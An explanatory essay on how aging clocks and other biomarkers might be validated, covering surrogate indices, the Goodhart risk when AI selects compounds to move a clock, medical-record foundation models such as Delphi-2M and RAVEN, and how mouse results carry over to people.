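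More trials could start collecting the samples needed to measure aging clocks. Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, asks whether an ordinary disease trial can also serve as a test of aging. If large trials of heart or diabetes drugs routinely measured these clocks, each would add a data point at a small fraction of the cost of a trial devoted to aging.

### Starting with faster outcomes

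Researchers could also validate a clock against outcomes that occur sooner than death. People in their late seventies often become frail, fall or lose the ability to live independently within a few years. If a clock predicted how well treatments prevented those outcomes, a company could use it to test drugs meant to prevent them, and patients would benefit even if nobody knew the drugs' effect on lifespan.

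Using the faster outcome to link a clock to survival would be riskier. Suppose effects on a clock predict effects on frailty with an $r^2$ of 0.7, and effects on frailty predict effects on survival equally well. If the errors in the two steps are unrelated, the clock will predict effects on survival with an $r^2$ of only about 0.49. A drug that strengthened muscles, for example, might reduce frailty without affecting cancer or dementia.

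A good AI model could search medical records for early changes more closely linked with later survival. It might also combine walking speed, memory and hospital visits into a better early outcome than any of them alone. But without trials, it could be wrong about treatments for the same reason CAST's cardiologists were.

### Combining many markers

If one marker misses some of a drug's effects, a broad set of markers might catch them. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang developed this idea in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). For an aging drug, their method would work as follows:

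1. Take records of people whose early measurements and later outcomes are both known, and train a model to predict the outcome from the measurements.
2. Run a short randomized trial of the new drug and take the same measurements.
3. Use the model to predict each participant's outcome, and compare the averages of the two groups.

The estimated long-term effect is the difference between those averages:

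$$\hat{\tau} = \overline{\hat{Y}(S)}_{\text{treated}} - \overline{\hat{Y}(S)}_{\text{untreated}}$$

Here $S$ is the set of early measurements and $\hat{Y}(S)$ is the outcome the model predicts from them. If the model predicts that 17 percent of the treated group and 20 percent of the untreated group will die within ten years, the estimated benefit is 3 percentage points. Nobody in the original records needs to have taken the drug, so researchers could use UK Biobank or a similar study to evaluate a drug invented last year.

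Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training program in California. They could estimate the program's average effect on employment over nine years from employment in the first year and a half.

The method depends on three assumptions. The trial must assign the treatment at random, which is easy to arrange. The treatment must affect the outcome only through the measurements in the index, which is Prentice's last criterion applied to a group of markers. And a given set of measurements must predict the same outcome in the trial as in the original records.

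Fluoride shows how the last two can fail. It makes bones denser but also more brittle. In ordinary records, people with denser bones break fewer of them, because almost none of these people have bones made brittle by fluoride. A model trained on those records would predict that fluoride prevented fractures. It could avoid the mistake only if the index also included a measure of brittleness and the records included people with brittle bones.

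AI could improve the index considerably. A large model could use thousands of proteins, scans and medical notes, while an older statistical method might handle a few dozen measurements. With wider coverage, the measurements would be less likely to miss an important effect of a drug. But a model could predict deaths perfectly among untreated people and still be wrong about a drug that put the body into a state no untreated person had been in. Athey and colleagues showed how to put bounds on the possible error under further assumptions. To check those assumptions for aging drugs, researchers would again need some trials with long-term outcomes.

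### What happens when drugs are designed to improve the clock

All these replies are weaker if an AI system designs drugs specifically to improve the marker. SABRE validated bone density using drugs that companies had developed to prevent fractures. The relationship between density and fractures might not hold for a compound chosen from a library of a million because it raises density the most.

A simple model shows how badly the relationship could break down. Suppose a compound's effect on a clock is the sum of a real effect on aging and a separate effect on the clock's chemistry:

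$$C = A + E$$

Suppose both vary randomly between compounds, with an average of zero, in a bell-shaped distribution. If the real effects have a standard deviation of 0.1 years and the chemical effects one of 1 year, the expected real benefit of a compound is only about 1 percent of its apparent benefit:

$$\frac{0.1^2}{0.1^2 + 1^2} \approx 0.01$$

The top-scoring compound out of a million would make people look nearly five years younger on the clock, but its expected real benefit would be about 18 days. Searching more compounds would raise the apparent benefit but barely change the real one. If the compounds that changed the clock most were also the most toxic, the top-scoring one could shorten lives.

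This danger is why Amodei wants biomarkers that resist Goodhart's law. A better clock would reduce the danger by making the chemical effects smaller. Researchers could also keep several markers hidden from the AI system that designs the drugs, and reject any compound that improved the target clock but none of the hidden markers. The hidden markers would have to measure different things, because a flaw they all shared would let bad compounds through.

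The best way to check a biomarker is to measure something closer to the outcome itself. According to IFP, before a company tests an osteoporosis drug in people, it must now show in at least one validated animal model that gains in bone density come with stronger bones, a test fluoride would fail. For an aging drug, a comparable check might be whether treated old animals are stronger, recover better from infection and live longer.

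## Foundation models and transfer between human datasets

Pretraining could reduce the number of people researchers need to study. They first train a model on a task with plentiful data, such as predicting the next entry in millions of medical records, and then adapt it to a task with little data, such as predicting who will benefit from a drug that only 200 people have taken. This approach, called transfer learning, is the main reason for building foundation models.

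### How pretraining saves data

A model needs many examples largely because it has many quantities to estimate. Suppose a researcher uses ordinary linear regression to predict an outcome from $k$ measurements in $n$ people. Errors in estimating the $k$ weights make the predictions worse. When $k$ is much smaller than $n$, this extra error, as a share of the error that would remain with unlimited data, is roughly:

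$$\text{extra error} \approx \frac{k}{n}$$

With 10 measurements and 500 people, the extra error is about 2 percent. But a set of medical records might supply 1,932 measurements per person, consisting of age, sex, and a count for each diagnosis and drug. The researcher would then need nearly 100,000 people to keep the extra error at 2 percent. If a pretrained model could condense those 1,932 measurements into 10 numbers that kept nearly all the useful information, 500 people would be enough again.

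A model can do some of this condensing because diagnoses and drugs occur in patterns. Someone who takes insulin almost certainly has diabetes, and a model can learn that from any large set of records, whatever the researcher later wants to predict.

Aratake, Tosaki and colleagues (2026), in *A Nationwide Japanese Medical Claims Foundation Model*, tested pretraining on hospital insurance claims. They hid 15 percent of the entries in the records of 1.6 million patients and trained models to fill them in. They then trained the same models to predict new cases of high blood pressure or kidney disease, or new prescriptions for two drugs, using only 100, 500 or 1,000 patients with known outcomes. The pretrained models generally did better than models of the same design that started from random weights, though not for every task and model size.

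*Scaling Recurrence-aware Foundation Models for Clinical Records via Next-Visit Prediction* (Gao, Rajamohan and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how many patients' records pretraining can substitute for. The team trained a model, RAVEN, on the records of about 900,000 patients in New York, then used it without further training to predict six new diagnoses at Stanford. They scored it by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random person who gets the diagnosis above a random person who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

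For high blood pressure, RAVEN scored 0.705, better than any of four rival models trained on up to 128 Stanford patients who developed the condition and 128 who did not. For pancreatic cancer, it beat rivals trained on up to 32 of each. But when the rivals were trained on all of Stanford's training data, the best of them beat RAVEN on every diagnosis, scoring 0.885 to RAVEN's 0.786 for pancreatic cancer. For these two diseases, pretraining substituted for dozens or hundreds of local patients, which would matter in a small trial, but it did not replace a large local dataset.

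The gain can also be small. Arango-Argoty, Kipkogei and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrained transformers applied to clinical studies improve predictions of treatment efficacy*, trained a model on 1,479 cancer patients and tested it on 150 lung cancer patients from a separate trial. Pretraining raised the C-index, which measures how often a model correctly picks which of two people will die first, from 0.616 to 0.643. Some of that gain could be luck, since the test included only 150 patients, but the pretraining required no new data because it used the same 1,479 people.

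Pretraining on one kind of data can also improve predictions from another. UK Biobank has diagnoses for nearly all its volunteers but organ scans for far fewer. *From Trajectories to Phenotypes* (2026) reports that pretraining on the diagnoses improved disease prediction from the scans, for both rare and common diseases.

### Where pretraining fails

Pretraining fails when the new task depends on something that never varied in the old data. One example is AI-PPG Age, a model trained on 212,231 UK Biobank volunteers to estimate age from the pulse wave, the change in blood volume that a fingertip clip or smartwatch detects with each heartbeat. The wave changes shape as arteries stiffen. *Benchmarking Open-Source PPG Foundation Models for Biological Age Prediction* (Brag, 2026) applied the model to 906 surgical patients in Seoul.

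The patients were aged 18 to 92, but the model's estimates all fell between about 38 and 67. UK Biobank enrolled people aged 40 to 69, so the model had few or no examples of pulses from 20-year-olds or 90-year-olds. Its average error was 11.5 years, barely better than the 11.9 years from guessing the average age for everyone. Anesthesia, which changes the pulse wave, probably contributed to the error. Training on another 200,000 volunteers of the same ages would not have fixed either problem.

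The difficulty is worse for new drugs. A drug's effects are not identifiable from records in which nobody has taken it, even with pretraining on more records of the same kind.

### How Delphi-2M works

Shmatko and colleagues built Delphi-2M from UK Biobank data and described it in *Nature* in September 2025. It adapts the design of GPT-2, an early language model. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and learn to predict the next one. Delphi-2M uses diagnoses as its tokens.

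1. The researchers turned each person's medical history into a list of first diagnoses, with the person's age in days at each. The model can predict 1,256 diagnoses and death. It also takes sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking into account, but does not predict them.
2. Healthy people can go decades without a diagnosis, so the researchers added "no event" tokens at random, about one every five years. These let the model update a person's risks as they age, even if nothing has happened to them.
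3. GPT-2 records each word's position in the text. But a heart attack at 45 means something different from one at 85, even if each is the person's third diagnosis. The researchers therefore replaced position with age, which they encoded as a set of sine and cosine waves.
4. For each possible event $i$, the model estimates a rate $\lambda_i$, which is the person's current hazard of that event. It uses these rates to predict both what will happen next and when:

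$$P(\text{next event is } j) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{1}{\sum_i \lambda_i}$$

If someone's hazard of a heart attack is 0.02 a year and their hazards of everything else add up to 0.38, they can expect their next diagnosis in about two and a half years, with a 5 percent chance that it will be a heart attack. To simulate a longer future, the model repeatedly draws an event and a waiting time at random and adds them to the record. The researchers also trained a second version entirely on these artificial records.

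Delphi-2M was trained on data from 402,799 volunteers and validated on another 100,639. It was then tested on later UK diagnoses and on Danish registry data, with a one-year gap between the last data the model could use and the diagnoses it had to predict.

| Test | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| UK volunteers kept out of training, next diagnosis | 0.76 |
| The same volunteers, ten years ahead | 0.70 |
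| UK volunteers, diagnoses after a one-year gap | 0.69 |
| 1.93 million Danes, after a one-year gap, no retraining | 0.67 |

The researchers compared people of similar age and the same sex, so the model could not score well just by predicting that old people get sick. Its score dropped only slightly between Britain and Denmark, which is impressive because the Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or drinking. Much of what the model learned evidently applies outside UK Biobank.

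But an AUC of 0.70 still leaves much uncertainty about any one person. When the researchers simulated the lives of about 63,600 volunteers from age 60, the simulated disease rates at ages 70 to 75 closely matched the real ones. But only 17 percent of the diagnoses simulated for each person's first year were correct, compared with 12 to 13 percent using age and sex alone. Twenty years out, fewer than 14 percent were correct.

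Delphi-2M predicted diabetes less accurately than a single blood test, HbA1c, which reflects average blood sugar over recent months. The comparison is a little unfair, because doctors also use HbA1c to diagnose diabetes, but it shows how much a history of diagnoses leaves out. A better model could not recover someone's blood sugar from records that don't include it.

Shmatko and colleagues also say the model is unreliable above age 80, because UK Biobank has little follow-up of people that old. This is a serious gap for aging research, since a trial that counts deaths can finish fastest by enrolling people in their eighties.

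Some of the patterns Delphi-2M learned reflect which records UK Biobank had. Its data come from hospitals, family doctors, registries and the volunteers themselves, and not every source is available for every person. Hospitals record 93 percent of cases of septicemia, a dangerous response to infection. The model predicts septicemia at eight times the rate for people with any other hospital record as for people without one. This is partly because people who go to hospital are sicker, and partly because UK Biobank had hospital records for only some people. The difference therefore does not show that staying out of hospital cuts the risk eightfold. Shmatko and colleagues warn against treating any of the model's associations as causes that someone could change to improve their health.

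### More data or bigger models?

Delphi-2M has 2.2 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), which take up about 9 megabytes. Shmatko and colleagues tried many sizes and found that about 2 million parameters worked best for the UK Biobank data. A larger model would have been easy to train but no more accurate, so computing power was not the limit.

The data are small by the standards of language models. *Marrying Generative Model of Healthcare Events with Digital Twin of Social Determinants* (2026) reports about 16 diagnoses per person for 448,651 UK Biobank volunteers. The total, about 7.3 million, is close to the number of words in eighty novels.

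Larger collections of records support larger models:

| Model | Patients used for training | Best size found |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | 0.4 million | about 2 million parameters |
| RAVEN | 0.9 million | 144 million |
| Japanese claims model | 1.6 million | 32 to 101 million for diseases, 11 million for prescriptions |
| Comet | 118 million | 1 billion, the largest tested |

The designs differ too much for an exact comparison. Comet's records, for instance, include laboratory results and procedures as well as diagnoses.

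The number of people in a dataset can also be a misleading measure of how much data a model has to learn from. In *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology*, Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues (2026) trained HealthFormer on only about 15,000 people. The model kept improving up to 139 million parameters, the largest size they tested, probably because the underlying study measured each person in great detail. The data cover 667 kinds of measurement, including sleep, gut bacteria, body scans and continuous blood sugar.

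Gao and colleagues did the most to separate the effects of data and model size. They found that past a fairly small model size, adding data improved predictions more than enlarging the model did. They trained more than 80 versions of RAVEN, with eight model sizes and four amounts of data, and let each train until it stopped improving. Increasing the number of patients from about 90,000 to 900,000 raised the average AUC for predictions five years ahead from 0.723 to 0.752. Increasing the model from 0.7 to 2.8 million parameters raised it more, from 0.706 to 0.748, but a further fiftyfold increase added only 0.004. Beyond 144 million parameters, accuracy leveled off or fell because the larger models began to memorize their training data.

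Even so, adding patients brings diminishing returns. If each further tenfold increase in patients added another 0.029 to its AUC, RAVEN would need 90 million patients to reach about 0.81.

Researchers describe such patterns with scaling laws, equations that relate a model's accuracy to its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. For Comet, Waxler and colleagues found that the best use of ten times as much computing power was to train a model about 3.3 times as large on about 3.3 times as many tokens. *Scaling Electronic Health Record Foundation Models for Population Health Management* (2025) found that the same increase should go more toward data, with a model 2.2 times as large and 4.9 times as many tokens.

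Medical models also need far more data for their size than language models do. Waxler and colleagues put the best ratio at about 1,000 tokens per parameter, whereas *TWICE* (2026) cites about 20 for the language model Chinchilla. The largest version of Comet has a billion parameters and trained on 1.7 trillion tokens. Its records contain only about 136 billion training tokens, so the model went through them about a dozen times.

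Waxler and colleagues found that accuracy on most tasks was still improving, and they expect larger models to do better. But by their ratio, a model ten times as large would need more than 70 times as many tokens as the records contain. Using all 300 million patients in Epic's pool instead of 118 million would less than triple the supply of tokens. Repeating records can make up some of the difference, but RAVEN's results suggest that repetition eventually stops helping.

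General medical knowledge did not make up for a lack of training on records either. Gao and colleagues gave the same patient histories, written out as text, to MedGemma, a medical language model with 27 billion parameters. Its average AUC for predictions five years ahead was 0.638, compared with 0.752 for RAVEN, a model less than a hundredth the size of MedGemma. Newer language models would probably do better, but they too would lack any information the records leave out.

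Many of the records are also too short for aging research. Half of the patients in the Japanese claims data had records covering 249 days or less, so another million such patients would help a model predict kidney disease within the next year but not the effects of taking a drug for decades.

### Aging clocks from small samples

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built TGAge, an aging clock for residents of American assisted living facilities, which house older people who need some help with daily life. The clock uses 24 routine measurements, including blood pressure, kidney function and blood cell counts. The researchers started with 1.2 million residents, but only 0.87 percent had all 24 measurements, which left 5,608 stays for training and 4,908 for testing.

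With so few examples, they used a foundation model for tables called TabPFN, which its developers had pretrained on artificial tables. TabPFN takes the whole training table as input, along with a new person's measurements, and estimates that person's risk of death without any further training. TGAge then uses the Gompertz law to convert the risk into years:

$$\text{age gap} = T_2 \cdot \log_2 R$$

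Here $R$ is the person's risk divided by the usual risk for their age and sex, and $T_2$ is the time the death rate takes to double. Twice the usual risk therefore adds one doubling time to a person's age.

TGAge's C-index was 0.683 for women and 0.728 for men. A standard survival model scored 0.644 and 0.699 in the same test, so the foundation model extracted more from the data. But the next-best predictor for women, at 0.651, was an index of how often they had laboratory tests and transfers. It scored higher than every older clock, probably because staff test and move residents more often when they are ill. Much of what a clock measures in such a frail group may therefore be current illness.

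Data were scarce in this case partly because the model required complete measurements, which led Li and colleagues to discard more than 99 percent of the residents. They plan a version that can handle gaps. Better AI could therefore reduce this kind of shortage without anyone collecting new data.

Pulse-wave models appear to need data from more people. Besides testing AI-PPG Age, Brag fitted a simple regression to the output of a general pulse-wave model not trained to estimate age. The average error fell from about 10.5 years with 20 training patients to about 9.2 with more than 700, and was still falling. Apple's PpgAge, which used data from 213,593 people, has an error of 2.43 years.

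Brag attributes the gap to the number and kind of people rather than the model's design. The number alone probably can't explain it, because if the error kept falling at the same rate with each doubling of the data, it would still be about 7 years with as many people as Apple had. Apple's participants were also healthier, and Apple could combine thousands of recordings per person over 30 days, whereas Brag had at most 50 ten-second recordings of each patient, made during surgery. Better measurements of each person may have mattered more than the number of people.

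*OncoTraj* (2026), which provides a small public dataset on drug resistance in lung cancer, offers similar advice. Its developers expect advanced models to overtake simpler methods only once datasets include 1,000 to 10,000 patients. Until then, they think effort is better spent collecting data than designing models.

Language models might need less data because they already contain medical knowledge from their training text. *Large language model-based biological age prediction in large-scale populations* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025) used one as an aging clock. Li and colleagues compared TGAge with a clock of this type, which had the lowest C-index of all the measures they tested, 0.561 for women and 0.616 for men. But they built that clock from ClinicalBERT, a much older and smaller language model, so its results are weak evidence of how well the original would have done.

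Insilico Medicine has trained small language models specifically on aging data. *Smaller AI models challenge ‘bigger is better’ thinking in longevity research* (Hussain, 2026) reported in October that these models could match or outperform larger ones. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) tested one of Insilico's models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions about aging. Xu and Chen preregistered their analysis, meaning they fixed it in advance. An audit of an earlier experiment with this model had found that the software was showing it the correct answer before each question.

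The specialized model got 63.1 percent right, compared with 53.9 percent for always giving the same answer. A general model with 14 billion parameters scored 20.3 percent. An automated search for better prompts raised its score to about 54 percent, no better than a constant answer, and it reached that score on the mortality questions by answering "Yes" at least 94 percent of the time.

The specialized model scored about nine points higher than giving the same answer every time would, but that comparison does not show how much its training on aging data contributed. Xu and Chen say that none of their results are evidence about the biology of aging. Both models are far smaller than the best models of late 2026, so the test does not show what those could do.

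### Familiar drugs and untried ones

HealthFormer comes closest to predicting what a treatment will do. Lutsker and colleagues make two copies of a person's record, add a drug to one, and compare the model's predictions. For a patient with an LDL cholesterol level of 160, for example, the model predicts 110 with a statin and 175 without.

They compared such predictions with 41 results from published trials of drugs, exercise and other treatments. The model got the direction of the effect right every time, and 30 of its 41 estimates fell within the trial's margin of error. Most of the trials found that treatment improved the measurement in question, so someone who always predicted an improvement would have done about as well on direction. Predicting the size of an effect is harder, and 30 out of 41 is a good result for a model trained on data from people whose treatments were not randomly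 assigned.

The errors were largest for some of the strongest drugs. The model predicted that rosuvastatin would lower LDL cholesterol by 25 percent, but the trial found 46 percent. For high-dose semaglutide, it predicted a weight loss of 8 percent, but the actual loss was 15 percent. Few people in the training data had changes that large, and the data did not distinguish strong doses of statins from moderate ones. This would be a serious weakness in a search for aging drugs, because the most valuable candidate would have a larger effect than anyone has seen.

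In a separate test on 200 people in a nutrition trial, the model predicted how each person's measurements would change over six months. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.64 with the actual changes when it also had data collected during those six months. With only the measurements from the start of the trial, the correlation was 0.39.

All of these tests used measurements such as cholesterol and blood pressure, which change within weeks or months, and none used disease or death as an outcome. Lutsker and colleagues say the model learns associations and does not establish what a treatment causes.

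The effects of a drug that nobody in the data has taken are even harder to predict, but there is a partial workaround. Lutsker and colleagues simulated a breathing machine for sleep apnea by entering a 75 percent drop in breathing interruptions into the model. A researcher could similarly enter the changes that a new aging drug caused in a short trial, and use the model to predict what would follow. That amounts to a surrogate index, and it would fail for the same reason as with fluoride if the drug also had effects that the model's data did not cover.

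Of the four tasks, these models help most with prediction. They can also suggest possible causes of aging, or existing drugs that seem to do more good than expected. Researchers would have to check each suggestion another way, because the associations might come from who gets treated or whose records are missing.

Better prediction could make it somewhat easier to prove that a treatment works, because a trial needs fewer volunteers if more of them are about to fall ill. The 5 percent of cases that RAVEN ranked as riskiest for dementia included 29 percent of those who developed it within two years, so the rate in this group was almost six times the average. A dementia trial that enrolled only such people could be about a sixth as large. Enrolling older people would achieve some of this reduction without AI, but RAVEN adds information. Among people aged 45 and over, its AUC for heart failure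 within two years was 0.810, compared with 0.739 for a model that used simple facts such as age, sex and number of visits.

A trial like that would favor drugs that work late, in people already close to disease. Researchers would still have to give people the drug and wait for results. Pretraining on human records can't show the effects of a drug that no human has taken, so researchers usually look for them first in animals and cells.

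## Transfer from animals and cells to people

Researchers can give a treatment to hundreds of mice, record when each one dies, and have a result in three or four years. *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs* (Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller, 2026) estimates that such a study costs $100,000 to $300,000. TAME, the proposed metformin trial, would cost about $50 million, and most of its volunteers would still be alive at the end. Roundworms age about fifty times as fast as mice, and one project proposes to test a million treatments on them within a few years for less than $5 million.

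The best mouse data come from the Interventions Testing Program (ITP), which the US National Institute on Aging funds. Three laboratories test each treatment on genetically varied mice of both sexes, with enough mice for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10 percent change in lifespan. Fourteen drugs, supplements or combinations have significantly lengthened life in at least one sex. Rapamycin, an immune-suppressing drug for transplant patients, raised median lifespan by 23 percent in males and 26 percent in females. It worked about as well when treatment began in middle age.

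### What has to carry over

A mouse result is good evidence about people only if the treatment acts on the same process in both species and researchers know how to convert the size of the effect. A 25 percent increase in lifespan adds about seven and a half months for a mouse that would have lived two and a half years. A person who would have died at 80 would live to 100 if the gain is proportional to lifespan, but would gain only seven and a half months if it is a fixed amount of time. Data from mice alone fit both possibilities equally well.

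Mice and people also differ in what they die of. About 80 percent of the ITP's mice die of cancer, compared with about a fifth of Americans. A drug that halved the rate of cancer deaths and did nothing else would cut the mice's hazard of death by about 40 percent but the Americans' by only 10 percent, which would add about a year of life. Rapamycin seems to do more than prevent cancer. When pathologists examined mice at 22 months, before most would have died, nine of ten kinds of age-related tissue change were less common in the treated mice. Five of those differences were statistically significant, including those in the heart and tendons.

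A drug that protects mice might do nothing for people, because people may already have the protection it gives. A person has thousands of times as many cells as a mouse and lives about thirty times as long, which gives cancer far more chances to start, yet people are less likely than these mice to die of it. Human bodies must therefore already suppress cancer much better than mouse bodies do.

The same dose can affect males and females differently, even within one species. Canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, lengthened the lives of male mice but not of females. Old females had about three times as much of the drug in their blood as old males, and treatment that began at 16 months shortened females' lives. Nine of the fourteen successful treatments worked only in males at the doses tested. Since results so often fail to carry over from male to female mice of the same stock, it would be surprising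 if they usually carried over to people.

Whether a finding in animals applies to people can remain unknown for decades. Researchers reported in 1935 that rodents live longer if they eat about 30 percent less. Between 1987 and 2017, two American teams tested calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys. One found that it lengthened the monkeys' lives and the other did not, probably because of differences in diet and study design. In a two-year human trial, people could not eat as little as laboratory animals do. Their modest restriction improved measures of heart and metabolic health, but nobody knows whether it would lengthen their lives.

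Worms are more distantly related to people than mice are, but some mechanisms of aging are very old and shared by distant species. A gene whose counterpart affects lifespan in yeast is nearly five times as likely as other genes to affect it in worms. But acarbose, another diabetes drug that lengthens mouse lives, acts on digestion in ways that have no clear parallel in worms. Cells in a dish have no gut, so a search confined to them would probably miss acarbose. A search using "virtual cells", which are models trained to predict the results of cell experiments, would probably miss it too.

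### Aging clocks that work in many species

DNA methylation changes with age in some of the same ways in all mammals. Lu, Fei and colleagues (2023), in *Universal DNA methylation age across mammalian tissues*, measured methylation in 11,754 samples from 185 species, at sites where the surrounding DNA is similar across species. One of their clocks expresses age as a share of the species' maximum lifespan, so a 61-year-old person and a two-year-old mouse both score about 0.5. The clocks' estimates correlated with true age at about 0.96, and at as high as 0.94 for species left out of the training data.

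This lets researchers convert ages between species, but not the effects of treatments. The best evidence on treatments comes from mutant mice. Dwarf mice that lack growth hormone live longer, and the clocks scored them as younger than normal mice of the same age in every tissue tested. Mice that lack the hormone's receptor only in the liver do not live longer, and the clocks did not score them as younger. The liver result is valuable because a useful clock should not register changes that don't lengthen life.

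The clocks were less informative about people. Among 4,651 Americans in two long-running studies, each extra year on the clocks was associated with a 3 percent higher hazard of death. Under the Gompertz law, an extra year of actual age raises the hazard by about 9 percent.

Other methylation patterns predict the maximum lifespan of a species, with a correlation of 0.89. According to *Epigenetic clocks and programmatic aging*, these patterns form early in life and do not necessarily change with age. If they reflect why people outlive mice, much of the difference in lifespan may be determined long before anyone would take an aging drug.

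In *Universal transcriptomic hallmarks of mammalian ageing and mortality*, Tyshkovskiy, Kholdina and colleagues (2026) built clocks from gene activity in more than 11,000 samples from mice, rats, macaques and people. The paper's *Reporting Summary* (Tyshkovskiy and Gladyshev, 2026) lists 3,876 mice, 663 rats and 4,003 people. Some of the clocks estimate age, and others estimate expected mortality, which also accounts for how much a treatment or mutation lengthens or shortens life.

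The mortality clocks distinguished long-lived and short-lived animals from normal ones, while the clocks trained on age responded less to life-extending treatments. In people, the mortality clocks predicted time to death nearly as well as methylation clocks designed to predict mortality.

The team also made separate clocks for groups of genes with related functions. Calorie restriction mainly affected genes involved in metabolism and energy production. Liver tumors looked older on the clocks for inflammation and metabolism, but younger on the clock for the material that surrounds cells. An AI system that searched for drugs using only that last clock could mistake a cancerous change for rejuvenation.

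Different clocks can also give different ages for the same cells. Radiation greatly increased cells' age as measured by gene activity, but earlier research had found that it barely changed their methylation age. Tyshkovskiy and colleagues suggest that methylation records slow, cumulative change, while gene activity also reflects recent damage and repair.

They acknowledge that their clocks rest on correlations, which probably mix the causes of decline with its consequences and the body's attempts to compensate. An expert commenting for Science Media Centre Spain (2026) added that much of the evidence about mechanisms comes from animals. Much of the evidence about life-extending treatments does too.

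### Twelve signs of slow aging in mice

Austad and colleagues compare a typical aging clock to a car's odometer, which shows how far the car has gone. They would prefer a speedometer, a measurement of how fast an animal is aging now. They call this an aging rate indicator and define it as anything that differs between normal mice and slow-aging mice across many different causes of slow aging.

Researchers have proposed twelve candidate indicators of aging rate, based on ten kinds of slow-aging mice: five mutants, four groups on different drugs and one on a restricted diet. These mice had more of a heat-producing protein in their brown fat, for example, and more of a liver enzyme that may help the brain after exercise. In one experiment, the indicators were closely tied to lifespan. Ames dwarf mice normally live over 40 percent longer than other mice, but six weeks of growth hormone injections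 early in life removed both the extra lifespan and the changes in the indicators.

Researchers measured most of the drug effects after eight months of treatment, in 10 to 20 mice of each sex per group. If the indicators prove reliable, such tests would be about four times as fast as lifespan studies and cost a twentieth as much. But most of the evidence comes from one laboratory group and one stock of mice.

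In *Multi-tissue metabolomic signatures of five longevity interventions converge on ergothioneine*, Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues (2026) tried a similar approach with machine learning. They measured small molecules in seven tissues from untreated male mice and male mice on five life-extending treatments. They trained models on mice from four of the treatments and some of the untreated mice, then tested whether the models gave higher scores to mice on the fifth treatment than to untreated mice left out of training. The models did so in 33 of 35 comparisons.

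The models had no examples of the fifth treatment, so this is the kind of prediction a drug search needs. But all five treatments lengthen life in males, so the models may only have learned to recognize mice that were on a drug or eating less. An earlier study by the same group gives some reason to suspect this. Models trained on males predicted longer lives for females on canagliflozin and on 17α-estradiol, a form of estrogen, although neither drug lengthens female lives. Austad and colleagues take this as a sign that the two sexes share some of the same chemical changes. Anyone who had relied on the models to choose drugs for females would also have picked two that don't work.

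Badenoch and colleagues agree that the method still needs testing on treatments that fail. About 85 percent of the treatments the ITP accepts do not lengthen life at the first dose tried, so a screen would have to be good at rejecting them. The program has stored tissue from its 22-month-old mice since 2015, so researchers might be able to run this test without waiting for more mice to age.

Little of this work has been extended to people. Most of the twelve indicators require samples of organs such as the liver or brain, and researchers can so far measure only two in blood plasma. To find more, Austad and colleagues suggest testing the plasma of several hundred healthy people aged about 55 or 60, retesting the same people ten years later, and looking for molecules in the first samples that predicted how fast each person declined. Using the second samples already stored by UK Biobank could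 avoid most of that ten-year wait. The results would still not show whether those molecules respond to a drug.

Nobody knows how quickly the indicators change after treatment begins, even in mice. *LivAge*, which describes a gene-activity clock for mice, reports that the clock responded to eight months of calorie restriction but not to two. Eight months is about a quarter of a mouse's life. If an indicator took the same share of a human life to respond, a trial would need about twenty years to detect the change, but one year would be enough if it took the same number of months.

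### How often animal results carry over

Teslo says that only about 10 percent of drugs that enter human trials succeed, and that most animal results do not translate to people. Companies normally test drugs in animals first, so most of the drugs that failed had looked good enough in animals to justify a human trial. The figure covers all diseases, and some drugs fail for commercial reasons. Aging has no comparable figure because no drug for it has succeeded yet.

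Osteoporosis is an exception. A female rat whose ovaries have been removed loses bone much as women do after menopause, and its response to a drug predicts women's responses well. Osteoporosis drugs succeed in 83.7 percent of phase III trials, the large final trials before approval, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. Teslo attributes this higher rate to the rat model, but bone density scans may also contribute, since they let companies drop weak drugs after smaller human trials.

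Rats are a good model of postmenopausal bone loss because researchers can reproduce its main cause, the drop in estrogen, and measure bone the same way in rats and women. They have also tested several effective drugs in both, so they know the rat's response is informative. Aging has no single known cause to reproduce and no proven human treatment to check mouse results against.

Even an excellent animal model does not make it quicker to prove that a drug works. Teslo reports that only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development, mainly because fracture trials cost so much.

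Many AI predictions about aging have not even passed an animal test. In a review of AI research on aging in yeast, worms, flies and mice, Mahbub and colleagues found that only 3 percent of the studies checked their results in living organisms. Some of the others, such as those that only automated counting worms, probably didn't need to. But a promising gene or drug that a model picks out from existing data is still a hypothesis, and a first test in worms would take only a few weeks.

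### Learning which results to trust

A more capable AI might learn to predict which animal results will hold in people. It could consider whether the drug's target has the same function in both species, whether people can tolerate the dose, and whether the mice lived longer only because they had less cancer. It would need examples of treatments tested in both animals and people to learn how much weight to give each factor. Austad and colleagues make a similar point about AI and drug discovery. Someone training a model to tell dogs from cats starts with many pictures of each, but very few drugs lengthen mouse lives and none is known to slow human aging.

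Semaglutide, the active ingredient in Ozempic, may become a useful example. *GLP-1 Weight-Loss Drugs Can Slow Aging and Extend Life Span* (Sagar, 2026) reports that older female mice that received it lived about 12 percent longer. The table compares semaglutide with five other treatments.

| Treatment | Effect on median lifespan in mice | Evidence in people |
|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin | up 23% in males, 26% in females | small, short studies |
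| Calorie restriction | up 32% in males, 40% in females | better heart and metabolic measures over two years |
| Acarbose | up 22% in males, 5% in females | trials in people with diabetes or at risk of it |
| Canagliflozin | up 14% in males, none in females | trials in people with diabetes |
| Semaglutide | about 12% longer lives in older females | trials in people with diabetes, obesity or heart disease |
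| Metformin | no benefit on its own in the ITP | no significant difference in chronic conditions after two decades |

Only metformin has both a careful lifespan study in mice and a long randomized comparison of many age-related conditions in people, all of whom were at high risk of diabetes. There is therefore about one pair of mouse and human results by a strict standard, and about six by a loose one. Other old medicines that the ITP has tested might bring the looser count to ten or so.

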